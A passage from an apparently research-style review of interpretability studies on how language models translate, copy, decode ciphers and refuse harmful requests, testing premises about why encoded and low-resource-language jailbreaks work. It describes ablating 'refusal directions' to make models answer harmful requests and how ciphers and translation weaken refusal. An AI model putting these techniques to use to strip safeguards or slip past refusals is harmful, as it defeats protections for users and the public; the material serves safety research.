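If concept heads carry meaning rather than spelling, their output should make sense in another language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with two translation prompts. One asked the model to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. When they patched the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the meaning but not the output language, even though the second prompt contained no Spanish or Italian. Patching worked best with about 80 heads, and also worked to varying degrees in Llama-3-8B and with other sets of languages.

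A third group, called function vector heads, carries information about which task the model should do. Patching these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made Llama-2-7B translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The result depended on the languages, since the same patch from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Ablating function vector heads also damaged translation, as expected if translation requires information about both the meaning and the output language.

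Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, examined what each kind of head reads in Llama-2-7B. They used the weights of the concept heads to filter the vectors for city and country names, then computed sums such as Athens − Greece + China. Filtering raised the best accuracy, measured by whether the nearest word was the right capital, from 47% to 80%. Filtering through the token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The residual stream holds information about both meaning and spelling, and the two kinds of head read different parts of it.

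### The same computation in three languages

The evidence about internal mechanisms described so far comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its neurons with "features", units that often stand for one recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features led to an answer, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

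The prompt asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and oppositeness led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language. In its description for general readers, Anthropic writes that the concept of largeness "gets translated out into the language of the question".

The researchers changed each part separately:

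- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for antonyms and added features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **The word it acts on.** They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **The output language.** They swapped the features that detect the language, and the model gave the same answer in another one.

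A researcher can take the operation for "opposite" from an English prompt and apply it to a French or Chinese word, which is close to what the first premise describes. The mechanism for "opposite" is separate from the word it works on, even though the answer depends entirely on that word's meaning.

The match between languages was only partial. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuits, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. English was also partly a default, because the features for largeness had stronger direct links to the English words. The researchers had to add the new features at six times their normal strength to get synonyms. The method could not fully trace the step from "small" to "large", because that step works by changing where attention heads attend, which the approximate copy does not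 model.

Finding the opposite of a single word is also much simpler than translating a sentence. A broader test compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Many more were shared in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did. Longer texts in different languages therefore also produce shared representations, but this overlap does not show that the model uses them to translate.

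### Whether these mechanisms ignore content

The first premise holds for copying. Models have a route that can repeat meaningless text, and ablating it breaks that ability while leaving translation mostly intact. None of these experiments compared harmful with harmless passages, but heads that copy random tokens seem unlikely to depend on a passage's topic. The exceptions are rare tokens and long repeats.

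When a model copies a threat written in plain language, it still has access to what the threat means. The token heads and concept heads operate in parallel, as the paraphrases showed, and the token heads don't need the meaning to copy the text. A model is likely to copy text without any trace of its meaning only when the text means nothing to it.

Translation satisfies the premise only in its loosest, harm-neutral form. The same heads carry the meanings of many different words, and researchers can change the word without changing the task, but what the heads carry has to differ from word to word. A model must use the meanings of the words to translate "poison" into German as "Gift" and "gift" as "Geschenk", because their spelling would mislead it. These studies did not use matched harmful and harmless texts, so they did not test whether models translate harmful and harmless meanings equally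 well.

When a model translates a harmful sentence, it represents at least the meanings of the harmful words, so it is doing more than handling symbols. Jailbreaks in low-resource languages suggest that it may still fail to combine those meanings into a judgement that the request is harmful, or to act on that judgement.

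## How models reverse and encode text

Reversing a text or encoding it with a letter cipher doesn't require knowing what it means, but a model may use the meaning anyway. How much it relies on meaning matters for the jailbreak argument, because a model is most likely to process harmful text without working out its meaning when the request is encoded.

### Copying backwards

An induction head copies text forwards. To copy backwards, a model needs what Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues call an anti-induction head (*Born a Transformer*, 2025). Suppose a model is reversing "Harry Potter opened the door" word by word, with one token per word, and has written "door the opened Potter". As in forward copying, a previous-token head has already stored "Harry" at the position of the original "Potter". The anti-induction head finds the original "Potter" because it matches the current token, and copies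 the word stored there, "Harry". An induction head would instead copy "opened", the word after the original "Potter".

Both heads work by matching tokens, so in principle neither direction should be harder than the other. Veitsman and colleagues formalized this with C-RASP[pos], a small programming language that can count and compare tokens but can use positions only in limited ways. Earlier work had proved, under a formal model of training, that a transformer trained on short examples of a task will also handle longer ones if the task has a program in this language. Experiments suggest that transformers fail on longer inputs when the task has no such program.

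Programs exist for both forward and backward copying when every token in a text is different, but for neither when tokens can repeat. The theory therefore implies that repetition makes copying harder but direction does not. A program does exist for finding the token next to the first occurrence of a repeated token, but not for finding the token next to its last occurrence. A model can identify a first occurrence as it reads, because no earlier token matches, but whether an occurrence is the last depends on text the model has not yet read.

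### What pretraining changes

Veitsman and colleagues then tested four open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. The models had to copy strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits forwards or backwards, with spaces between the characters so that each was a separate token. Every model did better at copying forwards, at every length and with every prompt. The gap remained when the researchers removed the instructions and gave only worked examples, so words such as "backwards" in the instructions did not cause it.

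The researchers suggest that pretraining gives models more practice at continuing text forwards, which leaves them with stronger induction heads than anti-induction heads. Ablation supports the idea that the two directions use different heads. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, while removing the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

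Further training can remove the imbalance. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on texts of up to 100 tokens and tested it on texts of 101 to 200. It was perfect in both directions when no token repeated and worse in both when tokens did, as the theory implied. Small transformers can also learn reversal from scratch. Zuhri and colleagues include it among their copying tasks, on which standard transformers and a few newer designs did best.

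Repeated tokens did not hurt the larger models' forward copying of sequences up to 50 tokens long, but they did when the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin filler. The errors almost always began after a token that had several different successors in the original, where an induction head has more than one possible match. A more practical test used the history of a software project, in which a random-looking code identifies each change. The Llama models could list the codes almost perfectly in the given order but made more mistakes in reverse order. The Qwen models could not do the task at all.

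There is fairly good evidence that models reverse token sequences using a mechanism that ignores content. Backward copying depends on anti-induction heads, which match tokens regardless of their meaning. But the evidence comes only from test strings with no topics and from open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

Reversing the letters of an ordinary word also requires knowing how the word is spelled. *CharBench* (2025), a test of tasks such as counting and locating letters, reports an average accuracy of 50.3% across a range of leading models at the time. Accuracy fell as tokens got longer. Ciphers that work on letters are difficult for the same reason.

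### Why likely text is easier to decode

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 sentences in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each original sentence was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly, but only 13% of the low-probability ones. A model that applied the cipher's rule exactly would decode both kinds equally well.

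GPT-4 also restored the word order of reversed sentences more accurately when the result was a likely sentence (97%) than when it was not (53%). In one case the correct answer was "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings." GPT-4 swapped "totally" and "he", which made the sentence a little more like normal English.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect in terms of Bayesian inference. For a coded message c and a possible plain text t,

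P(t | c) ∝ P(c | t) × P(t).

The first factor on the right is how well the text fits the code, and the second is how probable the text is in general. The second factor makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because only one text fits the code. But when a decoder is unreliable, several texts seem to fit, and it may output the most probable one.

In the test sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose the code favoured "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times more probable in that sentence. Together, the two factors would favour "own" by 50 to 1. If the model were better at the cipher, so that the code favoured "owl" by a million to 1, the combined odds would favour "owl" by 1,000 to 1. On this account, the effect of probability should shrink as models get better at a cipher, even if they combine the two factors in the same way.

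GPT-4 was also much better at ROT13 than at ciphers that are just as simple but rarer. People use ROT13 online to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12 places. With a rare shift of 10 places, GPT-4's answers often had nothing to do with the message. Given a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper, it produced the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A fluent reply therefore doesn't prove that a model has decoded the message, so studies of whether jailbreaks transfer have to check decoding separately.

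GPT-4 did even worse at encoding text in ROT13 than at decoding it, correctly encoding 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. The gap is smaller than for decoding, perhaps because the encoded text is an improbable string of letters either way.

Names are hard to guess from context. A model can guess a missing verb from the rest of the sentence, but usually not a surname. In one breakdown of errors in *CipherBank* (2025), a collection of decryption problems, wrongly decoded names account for 40% of models' errors on reversed text and 38% on ROT13, more than any other cause.

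### Models that work step by step

GPT-4 is an old model, and the main tests above required it to answer without working through the letters. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model to decode seven-letter words by writing out one letter at a time. Some were real words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". Each letter can be decoded independently, so it should not matter whether the letters form a real word.

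Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models they tested solved shift ciphers by combining counting, memory and a preference for probable words. GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts without written steps, but averaged 32% accuracy with them. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again once it was quicker to count in the other direction, as one would expect if the model was counting but sometimes made mistakes. Accuracy also peaked at 13 places, the shift GPT-4 had seen most in training. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 did the equivalent task almost perfectly, so it could do the arithmetic.

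Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap between knowing a rule and applying it. They tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. In one version of the test, the model had to write out the cipher's table before answering. Its tables were correct, but it got only 2% of the answers right with a shift of nine places.

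OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 the cipher and reversal tasks from their earlier study. It did better than GPT-4, but likely text was still easier for it than unlikely text. The table shows the decoding results from all four studies. Only the first and last rows come from the same set of tasks.

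| Model | What it had to decode | Likely text | Unlikely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sentences in ROT13 | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, writing out each letter | Single words in shift ciphers | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | Texts with a three-place shift | 100% | 28% |
| o1-preview | Sentences in a shift cipher | 92% | 47% |

o1 also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was an unlikely sentence. When the answer was a likely sentence, it decoded a 12-place shift about as well as ROT13 but used far more tokens. On less likely sentences, it was less accurate with the rarer 12-place shift. Reasoning had made the model better at following the rule, though its performance still depended partly on familiarity.

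### What models could decode in 2026

Leading models now decode Base64 almost perfectly. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages, includes a simple check in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models read texts containing Base64 strings. The models recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages. They recovered 53 to 55 of 56 in hexadecimal, another standard code.

Models still make errors on less familiar ciphers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on ten cipher problems in August 2026. Some ciphers took several steps or encoded a letter differently depending on its position. The models could not use tools and scored roughly 50 to 60% on average. The design calls for answers that models can't guess from context, such as misspelled words, but the answers in the published examples are ordinary words.

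That average probably understates what the best models can do. The 16 models included small and older ones, and a correct answer was marked wrong if the model added an explanation, which Anthropic's models often did. Across the four text-only groups of tests, which included the ciphers, GPT-5.5 averaged 90% and Cohere's Command R+ averaged 19%. Neither *GardenBench* nor the Base64 check compares likely with unlikely text, so it is unclear how much of the effect McCoy and colleagues found remains in the newest models.

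Small open models do much worse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models in its tests could decode ROT13, and that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. Musawi and Lu found that even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed on every shift cipher they reported.

Accuracy depends on the length of the text as well as the cipher. If a model gets 99% of letters right and its errors are independent, it will get a five-letter word right 95% of the time but a 100-letter message only 37% of the time. In practice, the decline can be more sudden. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on tasks with a single correct output, such as long calculations. The chance of a perfect answer was high for short outputs but dropped steeply beyond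 a certain length.

### Ten ciphers and four models

These tests measure outputs. *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and compares their scores with those of GPT-5.

The experiment used 15 common words, such as "water", "horse" and "money", each a single token. In one task, the model saw the word and had to write it in a cipher. In the other, it saw a short definition and had to work out the word before encoding it. The two tasks gave 30 prompts for each of the ten ciphers. Each prompt included two or three examples and an instruction not to reason first. Only exact answers counted as correct.

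| Cipher | What it does | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | Replaces some letters with similar-looking digits | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | Moves letters within a word and adds an ending | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Rail Fence | Reorders the letters in a zigzag | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Base64 | Replaces groups of three bytes | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Caesar | Moves each letter three places | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
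| ROT13 | Moves each letter 13 places | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so that a becomes z | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère | Moves letters by amounts that depend on a keyword | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Morse code | Replaces letters with dots and dashes | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | Replaces letters with 0s and 1s | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |

GPT-5 made one mistake in 300 prompts, while Llama scored zero on seven of the ten ciphers. Many of Llama's and Gemma's answers were wrong by only one or two characters, so a model that scored zero on a cipher may still have partly applied it. GPT-5's score is limited evidence of its ability, because short, common words are the easiest case and a reasoning model may still reason when told not to.

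### From the word to its code

Gross and colleagues then used the logit lens on prompts that the open models had answered correctly. When Llama turned "water" into the Leetspeak "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. At layer 28, the model began to break the word into pieces, such as "wat" and "wa". The Leetspeak characters appeared only in the last two layers. Qwen followed the same order, with the English word at layer 32 and the Leetspeak characters at layers 35 and 36. In Gemma, the English word appeared at layer 33 and the Leetspeak version at layer 40.

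In the other direction, from cipher to English, the whole English word showed up as one token, so the models did not appear to work letter by letter. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when researchers split ordinary words in plain text into single characters, models similarly put the words back together internally instead of reasoning about the characters. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, found that the English words were easiest to read at around layer 58 of a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write its reasoning in ROT13.

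Gemma's Base64 encoding was the exception, because the English word never appeared and the model went straight to the first two characters of the code. Gemma may have memorised the codes, since every word stood alone in these prompts and so had only one code to remember. Longer texts that place the same word at different positions would show whether Gemma could apply the encoding rule or had only memorised the results.

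These logit-lens readings are only correlational. A more convincing test would replace the internal state for "water" with the one for "horse" and check whether the model then wrote "horse" in the cipher. The experiment on antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku used this kind of replacement, but Gross and colleagues did not report one for ciphers.

### Steering towards a cipher

Researchers tried to isolate the cipher itself by subtracting Llama's activations on English sentences from its activations on the same sentences in ROT13. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered other prompts. If the difference had represented the rule for ROT13, the model should have started writing in ROT13.

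Sometimes it did, but it also answered in Swahili, Welsh, Somali, Greek, Lithuanian and other languages, most of which Llama does not officially support. Vectors made from shifts of 7 and 21 places often produced ROT13 or a three-place shift instead of the intended cipher. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, behaved similarly, although its output more often stated that it was in a particular language when it was not. Steering had little effect on Gemma and Qwen at ordinary strengths and produced mostly random text at very high ones.

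The researchers also averaged the Llama models' representations of prompts in 16 languages and ten ciphers. The ciphers clustered together, and some languages with little text online, such as Inupiaq and Amharic, lay closer to them than French or German did. Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that models may treat ciphers somewhat like languages. A simpler reading is that the vector represented "unfamiliar text that isn't English". Either way, the vector did not carry a particular rule that the model could apply to any word, as a separate, content-independent operation would require. The method may also explain the failure, as the researchers say they may not have found the right layers or prompts for Gemma and Qwen.

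### How the answer changes with ability

Of the claims about rule, accuracy and mechanism, only the one about the rule holds for every model. The claim of equal accuracy clearly failed for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1. In the two of these models that McCoy and colleagues tested, it failed on ciphers and on reversal. The newest models decode Base64 so well that there is little room for a difference in accuracy, at least on short messages. Whether a difference remains on harder ciphers and longer texts is an open question.

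The claim about mechanism has better support for reversal than for ciphers. Reversal depends on attention heads that match tokens without regard to meaning. The little evidence on ciphers comes from small models and common words, and suggests that the models usually represent the English word when encoding or decoding it. No one has shown that the same components encode every word, and Gemma seems to have handled Base64 differently from Leetspeak. GPT-5 may handle ciphers in another way altogether.

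The effect of a cipher on a request therefore depends on how well the model can decode it. A model that cannot decode the cipher receives a meaningless string. A model that decodes it unreliably fills the gaps with probable words, so it relies on the meaning of the sentence to read it. A strong model recovers even improbable text almost exactly, so its behavior is much closer to what the first premise requires.

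The effect of probability gives little reason to expect models to decode harmful requests less accurately than harmless ones, except perhaps when a request depends on a rare name or technical term. However, none of these studies compared matched harmful and harmless texts. The studies make it harder to argue that a model decodes a request purely as symbols, since the plain words seem to be present inside the model even when it does not write them out.

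## What triggers a refusal

The argument's second premise is that refusal depends on the model recognising harmful content, not just on the wording or look of a prompt. Researchers have tested this mostly by finding the internal states that come before a refusal and changing them.

### One direction that controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the refusal direction, r, as a difference between averages of the residual stream:

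r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests)

The researchers computed a separate r for each layer at each marker token after the request, and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals.

If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, ablating the direction turns a state x into

x − (x · r̂) r̂.

Suppose the stream held only two numbers, and its average was (5, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 3) on harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0), and removing it turns a state of (4, 7) into (0, 7). Adding r to a harmless request's state of (1, 6) gives (5, 6), which matches the harmful average along r.

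The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer and position, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests, such as the one about yoga.

Something in the residual stream therefore controls refusal, but it may not be the recognition of harm. The models refused almost every harmful request and answered the harmless ones, so the subtraction could not separate "harmful" from "about to be refused". The researchers also chose r for its effect on refusals, so it could carry a decision to refuse that is based on a judgement made elsewhere in the model.

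### More than one direction

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found "cones" of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. A cone is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts.

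The basic directions were at right angles to each other, but removing one could still weaken another in later layers, so the right angles alone didn't show that the mechanisms were separate. Wollschläger and colleagues set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several directions that met it. In the smallest Gemma model, removing four or more of these together stopped more refusals than removing the averaged direction did. The search optimised all of these directions towards the same target answers, however, so it may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

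*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests for things a language model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

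Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the strength used for Gemma, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from incomplete questions produced short statements of confusion, while those from safety prompts produced talk of harm or illegality. Removing directions had less uniform effects. On a mixed pool of prompts, removing the direction for one category usually reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals, while removing one computed from all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87%. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features that all refusals share, plus many specialised ones.

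A model can refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. It may decline a garbled or half-decoded request because it cannot make sense of it, so the harm gap is more informative than the refusal rate alone.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added the two cases missing from the original comparison: harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. No new content appears between these two positions.

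At the end of the request, the model's hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to answer was closer to the harmful requests it refused than to the harmless ones it answered. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request was now among the ones it answered. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

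Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

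The cake example alone would be weak evidence, because an answer that stays at "No" could mean that the refusal direction had no effect. The harmful requests are stronger evidence, because adding the direction changed the model's initial "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented a judgement of harm, adding more of it should have reinforced "Certainly".

A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers agreed that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effect, which is to produce words of refusal. It is unsettled whether the direction also represents a decision to decline. The objection does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction.

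Recognition of harm also seems to survive changes that remove refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of them. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) detected harmful intent from the residual streams of 12 small open models, including some without chat training and some modified to stop refusing. These results fit Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn about harms in pretraining, but they show only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

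Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used activation patching to find where in the prompt refusal starts. They wrote 40 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that differed only in a key word or phrase, and patched states from the harmful request into the harmless one. Patching states at the harmful word could cause a refusal. So could patching states at the tokens just after it, where the effect was strongest in the middle layers. The effect was weaker at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually look. In plain text, refusal begins to form as soon as the model has read the harmful word. An encoded request contains no token for that word, so refusal can start to form only if the model works out the word.

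### The same request in 14 languages

Translation changes the tokens of a request but keeps its meaning, so it can help test which of the two triggers refusal. If refusal depended on particular English words, a refusal direction derived from English prompts should have little effect in Thai. The same direction might work in both languages if refusal depended on meaning. This is plausible because some attention heads carry the meaning of a word from one language to another.

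In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of three models answered in five of the 14 languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
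| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The rows differ, so refusal clearly depends on the form of a request as well as its meaning. But the mechanism is largely shared across languages. When the researchers removed the English refusal direction, compliance rose sharply in every language in which the models normally refused. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, raising compliance to about 90% or more. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, though Gemma still answered 28% of the Yoruba requests, down from 58%. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel.

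Before computing the refusal direction for each language, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. The parallel directions therefore show that refusals, when they happen, are represented similarly across languages, but not that the model recognises harm equally well in every language.

To explain the failures, the researchers measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests separated at the layer from which they took the refusal direction. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. They conclude that poor separation leaves models open to jailbreaks in other languages. But Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet answered more than 20 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba, so the score is at best a rough guide to whether a model will refuse. Wang and colleagues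 also call their analysis "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm, so the model could have recognized harm clearly earlier even if the groups overlap at this layer.

### Languages with little text

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very few resources for training models. In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered before and after removal of a refusal direction taken from each language.

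| Language of request | Normal | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

A model that already answers 88% of requests has little room to answer more. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the remaining room that each removal used up:

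Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction and Bashkir requests, this score is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.81. The English direction has a large effect even where the raw change is small. The Bashkir direction's score is 0.01 on English requests and −1.30 on Bashkir requests, where removing it made the model refuse more.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from the two languages in which the model seldom refuses have no reliable effect anywhere. The second claim is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance on Belarusian requests from 25% to 72%. Both directions are probably weak because the model refuses so rarely in these languages that the averages capture little about refusal.

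The model may still have a refusal signal in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer used for English, but the two were more alike at later layers. For Tajik, the closest match came at earlier layers. Adding the English direction also cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages. But adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so the drop in compliance doesn't show whether the model had recognised the harm.

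These results come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. The compliance figures also include every reply that was not a refusal, even if it was useless. In Belarusian, the model answered 25% of requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

### Recognised early, refused late

The clearest evidence on where the failure occurs comes from Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (August 2026), Kompella and Mahajan gave it matched harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

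The language of a request is much harder to identify from the middle layers than from the first or last. A probe identified it 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for different languages almost coincided, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The signal was stronger in English, where the vector had a length of 37, compared with 22 to 25 for the other languages.

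The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and it was largest at the end of the network. Kompella and Mahajan tested whether the two were nonetheless connected. Adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded before the output. Adding it again for every token the model wrote made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. The harm signal leads to refusal only if it persists while the model is writing.

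Two findings suggest what goes wrong after recognition:

- **Different experts.** At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At layer 18 the number was zero to two, about what chance would produce.
- **A brake on refusal.** Attention in the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusals for 54% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, and caused only one refusal among 35 harmless requests.

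The finding about experts is only a correlation. A direct test would be to route Hindi tokens through the experts that English uses and check whether refusals return. The finding about attention comes from an intervention, so it is better evidence that refusal can fail after the model has detected the harm.

A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. It also had some late components that pushed toward refusal and others that pushed against it. But this model did not reason in writing, so its results can't confirm that refusal forms gradually during the reply.

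### A link that can fail

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) both place the failure after recognition. The second paper compares languages grouped by how much data exists for them. In low-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests. They still answered harmless ones, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the result. The harmfulness of a request could still be read from the models' internal states, though the signal was smaller. Removing the harmfulness direction taken from high-resource languages reduced refusals. Adding it restored refusals in low-resource languages, but it had to be added at greater strength.

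Together with the results of Zhao and colleagues, this meets the test for the second premise, because adding the harm signal produces refusals and removing it prevents them. However, any direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may include some of the refusal signal. This overlap is less able to explain the selective effect in Sarvam-30B, where the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the one the researchers added, and adding the refusal direction itself did not reliably cause refusals.

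Detecting harm can cause a model to refuse, but doesn't guarantee it. When the harm signal is present and the model answers anyway, detection has worked but hasn't led to a refusal. The content of a request affects refusal only through this link between detection and refusal, and a change of language can weaken the link without hiding the content. An encoding, or a jailbreak that leaves the request in plain English, might do the same.

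This account probably does not cover the languages with the least data. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across many languages, found that a usable harm signal was often present but did not push the model far enough towards refusal. In the group with the fewest resources, however, the harm signal collapsed in all three models. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the more favourable results. Many studies compare harmful requests with harmless ones on unrelated subjects, which a model can tell apart by topic, so some of the apparent recognition of harm in low-resource languages may be recognition of topic. When the harmless requests are harder to distinguish from the harmful ones, the harm signal is worse in languages with fewer resources.

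### Objections to the evidence

Much of this evidence, including the parallel directions and the probe results, is only correlational. The interventions are stronger evidence, but adding a large enough vector can push a model into states that no real prompt produces. Joad and colleagues made Gemma refuse nearly everything, which shows how to force a refusal but not what normally triggers one. An intervention that restores refusals of harmful requests without changing how the model responds to harmless ones is more convincing, but few of these studies report one.

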